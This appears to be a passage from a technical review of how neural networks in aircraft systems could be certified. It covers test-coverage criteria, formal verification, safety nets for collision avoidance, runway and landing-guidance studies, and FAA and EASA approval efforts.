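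The scores based on MC/DC would be harder to act on. TinyTaxiNet has 192 pairs of neurons between its hidden layers, and the tests covered 53 of them by the sign-sign criterion. An engineer would have to explain the other 139, even for a network this small. High scores are not reassuring either, since ResNet20 had the highest multisection coverage of the four networks but classified only 68.7% of its test images correctly.

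DNNCov's top-k coverage score also does not match the paper's definition, under which a neuron is covered if it ranks among the k most active in its layer. With k = 1,000, every neuron in a 34-neuron network must qualify, so the score should be 100%, but DNNCov reported 0.59%. An applicant would need to find such a mismatch before relying on the tool, which is the purpose of tool qualification.

The researchers also planted a hidden fault in a digit reader. They added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, and the network learned to read any digit with that square as a 7. They then replaced up to 10% of a set of 1,000 clean test images with marked ones. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, but coverage rose for only five of the 14 versions of the criteria, none of them a form of neuron coverage or MC/DC. A runway network would have a similar fault if a landmark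 caused it to make errors. Even for those five criteria, coverage rose only after someone had put marked images into the test set, so an engineer could not have learned from them to look for white squares.

### A runway-sign detector at level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, built a network that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the sign. The same network could serve three products. One, which the team rated level D, reads signs aloud to the pilot. Another brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign (level C), and a third helps steer an aircraft with no pilot (level B or A). The team worked through the evidence only for level D.

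The team trained YOLO v2, a widely used object detector, on images from the FlightGear simulator. The network had to find more than 95% of signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in clear visibility. The team kept 500 of about 1,000 simulated images of four airports and set aside 30% of these for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network exceeded 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

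That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the network had found the sign in all 50 real images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 5.8%, slightly more than the requirement allows. The team also studied the network's failures on simulated test images and retrained it until it passed, so those images were no longer an independent check. EASA might tolerate some overlap at level D, though.

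The pass rules also leave gaps. The team calculated "precision" as the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs present. Most researchers call this recall, and it doesn't penalise false alarms. A network that found every real sign and also reported several imaginary ones would score 100% on the normal tests, although separate robustness tests did include images without signs. The robustness tests for signs in poor light accepted either a correct detection or no detection, so a network that never reported anything would pass them all. Missing a sign may be harmless when a pilot can see it, but not when the aircraft is steering itself.

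The team concluded that all 11 DO-178C development and verification objectives for level D can be met, although the study did not demonstrate every one.

| Objectives | What the team did |
|---|---|
| The program meets its requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs (2) | Tested the trained network on a PC |
| Every requirement has tests (1) | Sorted test images into folders by requirement, then reviewed them |
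| High-level requirements exist and are accurate and consistent (2) | Treated the training images as part of the requirements and reviewed both |
| High-level requirements comply with and trace to system requirements (2) | Used one set of requirements for both levels |
| Derived requirements go to the safety assessment (1) | Considered them when choosing a level, without a formal assessment |
| The software has an architecture, loads onto the aircraft computer and is compatible with it (3) | Left out as conventional work |

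The folders are simple and useful because a reviewer can open one and see which images test a given requirement. But the study left out the aircraft computer, so it has no results for the deployed version of the network.

The reasoning behind this approach comes from *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), which the same team first presented in 2021. They propose that engineers train the network as part of system design and then give it to the programmers as low-level requirements. A supplement to DO-178C already allows this for model-based development. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so engineers do not have to trace the network's weights.

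This reading of the guidance is reasonable, but it succeeds because the hardest objectives don't apply at level D. The outcome also depends on how the applicant classifies the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating them as a parameter file, like a configuration table. They rejected this because, even at level D, DO-178C would then require the applicant to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which they consider impossible for a large network.

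The missing objectives apply again at level C. In the sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues list neuron coverage as one possible replacement but say that researchers still need to analyse its dependability and relate it to the assurance levels. They also suggest recording each neuron's normal range and using it in flight to detect abnormal inputs, though they had not yet evaluated this idea. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), researchers have since demonstrated compatibility with conventional processes up to level C for runway-sign classification.

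### A naval plan for refuelling in flight

Lyon (2022), in *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance*, planned tests for an uncrewed US Navy aircraft that refuels from a tanker in flight. The tanker trails a 50-foot hose ending in a 27-inch-wide basket called a drogue. A network has to find the drogue, the coupling inside it and the tip of the receiving aircraft's refuelling probe. Lyon works within the Navy's flight clearance process and does not assign an assurance level from A to E.

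The plan builds up in stages:

1. Mathematical methods check how small changes to an image affect the network's answer.
2. A simulator presents weather, light and positions that would take too long to find in flight.
3. Laboratory tests run the network on the actual camera, with artificial scenery added to its view.
4. The network runs in the background while a pilot refuels another aircraft, so its mistakes have no effect.
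5. The uncrewed aircraft flies behind a tanker, first tracking the drogue and then making contact.

Each stage can catch faults that the one before it cannot. For instance, a simulator may not reproduce a hot camera's slower frame rate, but a laboratory test can. The background flights are especially attractive because they can provide images taken in real conditions at little extra cost or risk.

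Lyon counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 95%:

overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that the boxes cover

If the predicted box is the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A minimum overlap of 95% therefore allows an error of about 2.6% of the width, or 0.7 inches on a 27-inch drogue. The 50% minimum in the sign study would allow nine inches. Lyon says that the limit should depend on how accurately the probe has to meet the coupling. Setting it that way would trace the test limit to a requirement.

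Nobody can label the camera's images during a flight, so engineers can only note odd behaviour and calculate the scores afterwards from the video. Lyon also accepts that the aircraft could complete every test and still fail to recognise the drogue on its first day in service, and assumes that it already carries a certified safeguard for this. Lyon ran no tests, so the report describes how a programme could gather evidence but has no test results.

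### Proving a property of a collision avoidance network

A collision avoidance network is better suited to mathematical proof than one that interprets images, because it has only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, uses a table that scores every possible piece of advice in every situation, and the aircraft follows the advice with the highest score. Christensen and colleagues report that even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

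A property for such a network might be that it never advises a strong left turn when the other aircraft is more than 50,000 feet away. In symbols, with ρ for the distance:

if ρ > 50,000, then score(strong left) < score(clear of conflict)

A formal verifier tries to find an input that breaks the rule or to prove that none exists.

The faulty network from the analysis of neuron coverage is small enough to verify by hand. It outputs h₁ + h₂ + h₃, although it should output the larger of its two inputs. Suppose that x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.2, and that the property is "the output stays between 0.6 and 1". The verifier first calculates how far each neuron can vary:

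| Neuron | Sum before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | −1 to −0.6 | 0 |
| h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

Adding the outputs gives a range of 0.6 to 1.2. This proves the lower limit but not the upper one. The 1.2 is too pessimistic, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₃ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.2. The verifier therefore considers the two possible states of h₃ separately:

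- With h₃ on, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.
- With h₃ off, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

The property is now proved for infinitely many inputs, whereas a million tests from the same region could all pass and still miss a failure at an untested input.

However, this network is wrong almost everywhere in the region. For the input (0.8, 0.2), it outputs 0.6 instead of 0.8. The proof is sound, but the property is too weak to exclude the fault. Proof depends on requirements just as testing does.

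Proofs also become computationally demanding, because each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually by ruling out whole groups at once. Reluplex, introduced in 2017, was the first solver of its kind designed for neural networks, and its developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues explain that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size, which in practice confines it to small regions.

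Newer tools calculate an outer boundary around all the outputs that a region of inputs can produce. This is faster, but the result is inconclusive if the boundary is too loose, as with the 1.2 above. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both scalable and guaranteed to give a conclusive result. Neuron count alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a verifier can handle a network, since the width of the input region and the property also matter.

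### Safety nets: storing every known mistake

Christensen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by checking the network's answer at every point in the table. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct answer in a list, which is the safety net. In flight, the software looks up the current situation in the list and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The software can therefore give correct advice even with a poor network, although the list will be long.

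The team tested the idea on two simplified, open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They did not assign a design assurance level, but considered that wrong advice could be catastrophic, which would correspond to level A.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
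| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the flight computer's 512 MB. VerticalCAS needs about 810,000 corrections, which take up 99% of its 223 MiB, but the team estimates that a more compact file format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

With the corrections in place, the system agrees with the table at every point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives. Every point has been tested, so there is no need to estimate how the network will perform on untested ones (LM-04). The same check verifies the network against its requirements after training and again after implementation (LM-10 and IMP-11). The team used the same data for training and testing. This is valid here because the network only has to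 reproduce a known table, though it would normally invalidate the result.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft fly between them, so the software rounds each situation to the nearest point. HorizontalCAS has entries for 40 and 60 seconds before the aircraft are closest but none in between, so at 50 seconds it uses a time that is off by ten seconds. The original table-based systems blended the scores of neighbouring points instead. An earlier, 2021 version of the safety net divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check agreement throughout each box. This claim is stronger but covers only one moment in the encounter and fixed speeds for both aircraft. An applicant using the 2026 version would need to show that the rounding is safe, perhaps by simulating whole encounters.

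The safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table, so the applicant needs separate evidence that the table's advice is good. The check applies only to the computer that ran it, because the network could make mistakes that are not on the list if the aircraft computer rounds numbers differently. Repeating the check looks practical, since all 36.5 million VerticalCAS points would take about half an hour at the speed the team measured on a workstation.

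The size of the correction list is a harder problem. The simplified HorizontalCAS holds both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. If the full system also had 40 parts and its networks were still right 99.65% of the time, the list would take up about 2.2 GB, even at the 13 bytes per correction that the team gives for a compact format. That is more than four times the flight computer's memory. The team presents its results as a demonstration of the method and warns against treating them as a size estimate for a certified system.

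### GE's argument for a level A runway system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers what an applicant would have to argue at the highest assurance level. GE prepared the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. The hypothetical system in the report keeps an aircraft straight on the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's angle and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Losing this function or steering the wrong way could be catastrophic, so the team assumed level A.

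The network was an existing TaxiNet model. Its developers had shrunk each image from 128 by 256 pixels to 8 by 16 so that Marabou, a formal verifier, could analyse the network. They trained versions for different lighting conditions. The table gives each version's squared error on test images, where lower is better.

| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
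| Morning only | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

An applicant who tested the morning version only in daylight would have missed its failure at night. This directly supports measuring coverage over operating conditions. The version trained on all four conditions did better at night than the other versions, but its nighttime error was still four to six times its daytime error.

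These figures would not show that the network is accurate enough. They combine errors in distance and angle into one number, so an engineer can't tell which is larger. The report's example requirements include calculating the angle but set no accuracy threshold, so no test result could count as a failure. The images also came from a simulated camera on the right wing, at a single runway. They provide no evidence about the views from the nose and left wing, which the system also depends on.

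The argument uses the Overarching Properties, three properties that an applicant has to show the product has. The FAA and NASA are considering them as an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards do not suit.

| Property | Claim | Where data and tests enter |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements fully and correctly describe what is wanted | Training data must suit the expected operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples |
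| Correctness | The product meets those requirements in those conditions | Engineers test the trained network, then the version on the aircraft computer, with data that its developers have not used |
| Innocuity | Nothing beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect | A safety assessment lists possible failures, and a requirement must deal with each one |

Most test evidence supports correctness. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe tools, so an applicant could submit a neuron coverage score but would have to say which part of the argument it supports. A formal proof would be easier to place in that argument, because it shows directly that the network meets a stated requirement.

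For innocuity, Paul and colleagues ask engineers to identify every way the network could cause harm and to counter each one, either in the network's own requirements or in equipment that receives its output. This replaces tracing parts of the network to requirements. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. The approach is a practical way to deal with behaviour that no one can explain. But the argument is only as complete as the list of failures, and the team acknowledges that proving such a list complete is hard.

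The three networks must also fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 landings and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a billion landings. If just 1% of those failures have a shared cause, such as glare that affects every camera, the rate rises to about one in 100,000. The networks might then give the same wrong answer, so the flight management system would not announce a disagreement.

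Paul and colleagues assume that engineers will verify the image processing and the flight management system separately, under existing standards. They also rely on a filter to block images unlike those in the training data, but how to define such images remains an open question. It is also unclear how to test whether a large data set is representative and how to detect a network's failures in flight. The team leaves calculating a network's failure probability to future work. Without that probability, an engineer cannot show that three networks together meet the limit for a catastrophic failure.

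## Official assessments and first approvals

The FAA and EASA have taken part in several studies of how an applicant could show that a neural network is safe enough to fly. The studies did not approve any system, but they show how far engineers got when they applied the methods with certification in mind. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have since agreed on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising levels.

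### An industry study in 2020

One early study came from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative in Texas. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) summarises the work of specialists from ten organisations, including Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The group searched the literature, drew up a development process for learned systems and considered how to monitor them in flight.

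The group found plenty of research on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. DeepXplore, DeepGauge and other coverage tools already existed, so the shortage was probably of work connecting such tools to safety evidence. The group also concluded that the first learned systems in commercial aviation would stop learning before they entered service, and both authorities still hold this position.

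Its most practical conclusion concerned monitors, simple programs that watch the network's output and hand control to a trusted backup if the output leaves a safe range. Redman and colleagues considered a monitor adequate only if it can detect and stop bad output in time. If a monitor takes two seconds to react, an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second covers 120 metres before the monitor acts, so the safe range needs a margin of at least 120 metres.

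*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) adds two conditions that are hard to meet in complex systems. Engineers need safety limits that they can measure during flight and a backup that is simpler than the network and easy to verify. A monitor can easily check that a recommended altitude is within the aircraft's limits, but it will have difficulty detecting a 30-metre error in a runway position unless something else on the aircraft also measures that position.

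### EASA's two projects with Daedalean

EASA meanwhile ran two projects with Daedalean. The first produced the W-shaped process in 2020. EASA called its report "a first major step" towards learning assurance, but acknowledged that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case, a camera system for landing guidance. The second project filled in the later steps of the process in 2021, using a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an expanded edition of the 2021 report, concludes that the two projects investigated every step of the W. It includes a disclaimer telling readers not to infer anything about future approvals.

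The second report also corrects wording in the first that could suggest developers use the test data while they are still choosing between trained models. Cima and colleagues explain that this choice belongs to the training stage, which does not involve the test data. Developers may compare several models on the test data, but careless comparison can invalidate any guarantee about a model's performance on new inputs.

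Suppose a team trains 20 networks that all have a true error rate of 2%, and tests each on the same 1,000 images. If the networks' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will probably get only about 12 images wrong. The team would report an error rate of 1.2% for a network that is no better than the other 19. A team that keeps retraining and retesting on the same images runs a similar risk.

Cima and colleagues also treat detecting unfamiliar inputs as a prerequisite for any guarantee of performance in service. A performance bound calculated for clear daylight does not cover fog, so an onboard system has to recognise fog. This "out-of-distribution" detector is often a learned model, and the applicant has to test it too.

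### Landing guidance in flight

The FAA then worked with Daedalean on a landing system, partly to see whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the agency's certification rules. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and its flight tests. Daedalean employees wrote the report, and it is not FAA policy.

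One network finds runways in the camera image. A second network takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the chosen runway and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape and position in the image. Conventional software combines these numbers with the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position. A filter then smooths the results from successive images.

On 31 March 2021 the team flew the system over Florida in a small Cessna, with FAA staff invited aboard to watch. Two flights included 18 approaches, and each ended with a landing at Melbourne.

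| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses during sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two, no guidance on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance on all three, despite sun glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began closer to the runway as the light faded |
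| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landings | Good guidance by day, runway not detected in low light |

Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system "performed well" and that they understood its failures. The results support the claim about failures better than the claim about performance. On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view before the intended one, and the system could not determine which runway was the target. It calculated a very high uncertainty and gave no guidance, which is much safer than guiding the aircraft to the wrong runway. The team's remedy is to ask the pilot to confirm the target, but that would not help in the fully autonomous version they also studied.

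A list of operating conditions can omit factors such as parallel runways. The team found another such factor between airports, when the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

Another error came from the runway database, so testing the network alone would not reveal it. At Vero Beach 12R, the system slightly underestimated the distance and altitude because the database had the runway's width slightly wrong. A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway from a wider one farther away, so the calculated distance is proportional to the stored width. If the database gave 30 metres for a runway that is really 32 metres wide, an aircraft 2,000 metres away would appear to be 1,875 metres away.

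There are conflicting accounts of how the system performed in fading light. Balduzzi and colleagues write that on Sebastian 23 it always engaged more than a nautical mile out, and gave useful guidance even when the runway was barely visible in the camera image. They also report that the FAA pilots said it failed in the evening to detect a runway they could see. The final landing was well outside the system's stated operating conditions, which require the sun to be at least 5° above the horizon. The team had also switched off out-of-distribution detection because it was unfinished, so the flights did not test the component meant to recognise such conditions.

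EASA's rules for landing in poor visibility indicate how much 18 approaches can demonstrate. Luettig and colleagues report that one accepted method requires at least 46 successful approaches and 90% confidence. By the earlier calculation for failure-free tests, 46 successes support a true success rate of at least about 95%.

Even if all eighteen approaches had succeeded, they would have supported a success rate of only 88%, and some failed. They also took place on a single day at a few runways, so they were not a random sample of landings.

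Besides the flights, Balduzzi and colleagues measured how much of the range of positions their data covered, blurred parts of the image to see which ones affected the output, and calculated bounds on the error for new inputs. They also measured how long an error persists from one image to the next, which shows how far successive images count as separate evidence. This work addresses the fourth and fifth evidence needs, representative data and performance with stated confidence, much more directly than a neuron coverage score could.

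### EASA's search for usable methods

EASA's guidance set objectives but did not settle how to meet them, so the agency managed a research project on the question. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. According to EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the project aimed to recommend methods and tools for the requirements on machine learning components, with the W-shaped process as the reference. Numalis' *MLEAP project* (2024) reports that LNE, the French national measurement laboratory, led the work on data, Airbus Protect led on generalisation, and Numalis, a software company, led on robustness.

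EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a set of slides for a stakeholder meeting, reported "almost no dedicated tools" for checking whether data are complete and representative. Other EASA slides describe a "notable lack" of such tools and add that developers often address neither question. This gap is serious because both checks are central to EASA's guidance. The method that Stefani and colleagues published in 2026 fills part of it.

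On generalisation, Luettig and colleagues cite MLEAP for a warning that bounds based on a model's complexity can be misleading. Such bounds try to predict performance on new inputs from the training results and the size of the network. A simple version applies to any network whose weights fit into B bits of memory, trained on n independent examples:

margin = √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The term B ln 2 accounts for training having chosen this network from all those that B bits can describe. A tiny network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has B = 32,000. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the margin is about 105 percentage points. The bound is correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of only 1.5 points for 10,000 separate test examples, because the choice of network does not depend on them.

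More refined formulas give smaller margins, but an applicant who offers a bound under objective LM-04 should still state which kind it is. Luettig and colleagues conclude that developers have practical ways to improve generalisation, and that these need case-by-case evaluation.

### Taking a small system through the objectives

Luettig and colleagues looked for gaps by building a system and comparing the evidence with what certification would require. Their system, ADIMA, identifies the device on each connection of an aircraft computer by measuring how the device's voltage changes with current. They tried it with coloured LEDs. The same design could run cabin lighting at level D or emergency lighting at level A, where mistaking another device for a lamp might start a fire.

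ADIMA uses two small networks. An autoencoder reconstructs each voltage curve and rejects the device if the reconstruction is too far off. A classifier then classifies the LED by colour. The classifier scored perfectly on its training and validation data, but it identified every motor and empty connection it was tested on as an LED, mostly with a confidence score of 100%. On artificially aged LEDs, it was right 83.3% of the time.

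The perfect scores were weak evidence. The team had 1,600 curves from only 80 LEDs, each measured 20 times, and picked the training and validation curves at random. Most LEDs would then have curves in both sets, so the validation score mainly reflects how well the classifier recognises LEDs it was trained on.

The autoencoder correctly rejected the motors and empty connections, which is what the design needs it to do. It accepted a different type of green LED whose curve looked like that of a blue one. It also judged 14% of new LEDs to be aged and 16.5% of aged ones to be new. The system's requirement includes figures of 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives for judging an LED's health. The team accepted the higher error rates because an aged LED still lights up and a new one may have a manufacturing defect. That may be reasonable, but under DO-178C the team would have to write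 this allowance into the requirement before a test could pass because of it.

Luettig and colleagues compared the project with EASA's Issue 02 and found 13 objectives that the project did not cover. Some concerned plans and procedures outside the scope of a research project. Seven of the 13 do not apply at level D, including LM-04 on generalisation bounds, DM-08 on checking the data against the ODD, and LM-16, which Stefani and colleagues read as anticipating pairwise coverage. Better testing tools would help most with objectives like these.

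The team also tried the Overarching Properties, which Paul and colleagues used for GE's runway system. An applicant writes an argument that the product is safe, and reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. For the level A version, the team found several that it could not remove:

- Nobody could show that the list of operating conditions was complete.
- Nobody could list every device that someone might connect by mistake.
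- The team had no measure of whether its test data were sufficient.
- The team could not be sure that it had found every source of unintended behaviour.

A sound coverage criterion would remove the third of these. Luettig and colleagues do not think neuron coverage can do this, and call it "ineffective". They base this view on earlier studies, as none of their six test cases measures neuron coverage on ADIMA. It would have been convenient to measure on their networks, because the autoencoder's three hidden layers contain only 12 neurons.

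The official literature also leaves open how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) describes many kinds of evidence for a learned component, including how well the requirements and data cover the input space, but does not specify how much evidence a given level of criticality requires. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report from June 2026, reviews current verification methods and reaches a similar position. It calls for new standards and certification processes made for AI, better ways to handle uncertainty in a model's answers, and more research on monitoring in flight. The project behind the report ended in September 2024, so its conclusions may not reflect methods published since.

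### The cruise-level network that the FAA accepted

Collins Aerospace put a neural network inside an existing function, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. The company and the FAA treated the function as level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the compact network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins engineer Kyle Ford said at a 2025 conference panel that the aim was to test the certification path, not to offer a new capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

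Collins opened the process with a white paper containing three kinds of evidence:

- **Design and intended use.** The network's structure and its ODD.
- **Training.** The data, how engineers collected and selected them, the training procedure, and the tools and settings.
- **Verification.** Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for an advisory function.

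The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

Their list does not mention neuron coverage, which is unsurprising because Cofer (2023), the co-author from Collins, had already argued that structural coverage does not work for neural networks. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so the omission does not mean that the FAA rejected neuron coverage. An applicant at level C or above would have to address structural coverage, which Collins could leave aside.

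The function was also unusually easy to test. Engineers could presumably run the original algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for any combination of inputs, and so easily generate millions of labelled tests. They did not need to rely on disagreement between networks or metamorphic relations. A developer of a runway camera has no such algorithm. On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation said it was hard but manageable to prove that training data represent the weather, light and geometry of real operations.

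The agreement therefore shows that requirements-based tests, together with records of the data and training, were enough for one advisory function with little effect on safety. It does not show how many tests the FAA expected or what error rate it accepted, because applicants and the agency usually keep the details of such agreements private. The published list describes the paper that opened the discussions, and the final agreement may require more. The FAA approved a method, which Collins still has to apply to each piece of equipment.

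In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They did not name the products or the evidence, so their forecast does not show which tests EASA would accept. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) puts the first approval of Level 2 and supervised Level 3 systems as late as 2035. If both forecasts are right, the earlier approvals would be for Level 1 systems, which only assist a person, and would offer little evidence of how EASA would judge a network with more authority.

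### Whether an applicant could rely on the research tools

An applicant adding a coverage score to such evidence would first have to show that the tool producing it can be trusted. How strictly DO-330 treats a coverage tool depends on how engineers use it. Luettig and colleagues describe a middle group between tools that can introduce an error into the airborne software and tools that can only miss one. Tools in this group automate verification and let the applicant skip other checks. A coverage tool would join the group if engineers stopped testing or dropped a review because the coverage score had reached 90%.

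Machine learning also involves many more tools than conventional software. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a program that stores data sets and test results. It doesn't write or check software, so it fits none of the groups, yet a fault in it could mix test images into the training data. An applicant can avoid qualifying a tool by verifying everything it produces, but nobody can do that by hand for thousands of data sets, so another program would have to do it, and that program would need qualification.

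Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's objective LM-03 requires training tools to be qualified only if the applicant claims credit for the training environment, and that the preferred approach is to rely on that environment as little as possible and examine the fixed model. A developer can therefore train a network with ordinary research software and focus on independent tests of the trained network. This approach does not suit a coverage score, because the score is itself the evidence.

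The research tools would need work before an applicant could qualify them:

| What the applicant must show | Difficulty with the research tools |
|---|---|
| The tool runs on current software and someone maintains it | DeepXplore was written for TensorFlow 1.0.1, while the ADIMA team trained its networks with version 2.16 |
| The same tests give the same score | The NLC score changes with the order of the tests, and fuzzers make random choices |
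| The documents match what the tool does | DNNCov's top-k scores do not fit the published definition |
| The tool is qualified for this use | Publishing the code does not qualify it, because qualification applies to a tool's use on a particular project |

All of these problems can be overcome. A team can freeze an old version of TensorFlow, record the order of the tests and fix the starting value for a fuzzer's random choices. It can also check a coverage tool against networks small enough to calculate by hand. The earlier three-neuron network, for example, should score 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 as its three tests run in turn. A large network would need further checks, such as a second program, written by someone else, that recalculates the score for a sample of neurons. The applicant would have to pay for this work on top of the tests that the authority already requires.
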